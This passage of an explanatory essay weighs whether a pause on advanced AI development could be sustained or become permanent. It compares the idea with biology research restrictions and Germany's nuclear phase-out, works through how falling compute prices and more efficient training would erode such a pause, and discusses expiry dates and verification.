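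The biologists could resume quickly because they knew what would make their work safer. They could use sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that would not survive outside, and inspectors could check both. AI has no equivalent safeguards yet. Germany's decision also had older causes than a single accident. A large movement had opposed nuclear power for decades, and an earlier government had passed a phase-out in 2002. Public fear of AI is newer, but it grew quickly in 2026.

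Other differences make a permanent pause less likely for AI. Countries could give up nuclear reactors because coal, gas and later renewables still supplied electricity. If advanced AI could cure diseases or make a country much richer, a government that had paused its development would face strong pressure to resume. Software is also easier to copy and move than a power station, so a ban in one country would be harder to sustain while others continued developing AI.

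Critics of a long pause fear that, as computing prices fall and training methods improve, a small group might eventually be able to train a dangerous system cheaply, and that only a worldwide police state could stop it. The price of computing power has historically halved every two to three years. If a treaty made computing power ten times as expensive, the usual fall in prices would cancel the increase within about seven to ten years. If more efficient training methods also halved the computing power needed every nine months, the two trends together would cancel the increase in about two years.

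Supporters of a long pause answer that governments have restrained other technologies with ordinary laws. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them. A pause would also slow the trends expected to defeat it, because money and talented researchers would leave the field, and only a few companies can make the most advanced chips. These are good reasons to doubt that a pause of ten or twenty years would require a police state, but they are less reassuring about a pause of a century. Verification can also fail badly, as it did when the Soviet Union continued a secret biological weapons programme after signing a treaty against such weapons.

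To make a pause less likely to become permanent by accident, a government could give it an expiry date and require a new vote to extend it. It could also use the pause to develop tests that would allow work to resume. But with a fixed date, a company that dislikes the pause can wait for it to end, and the law might expire before anyone has made the next model safe.
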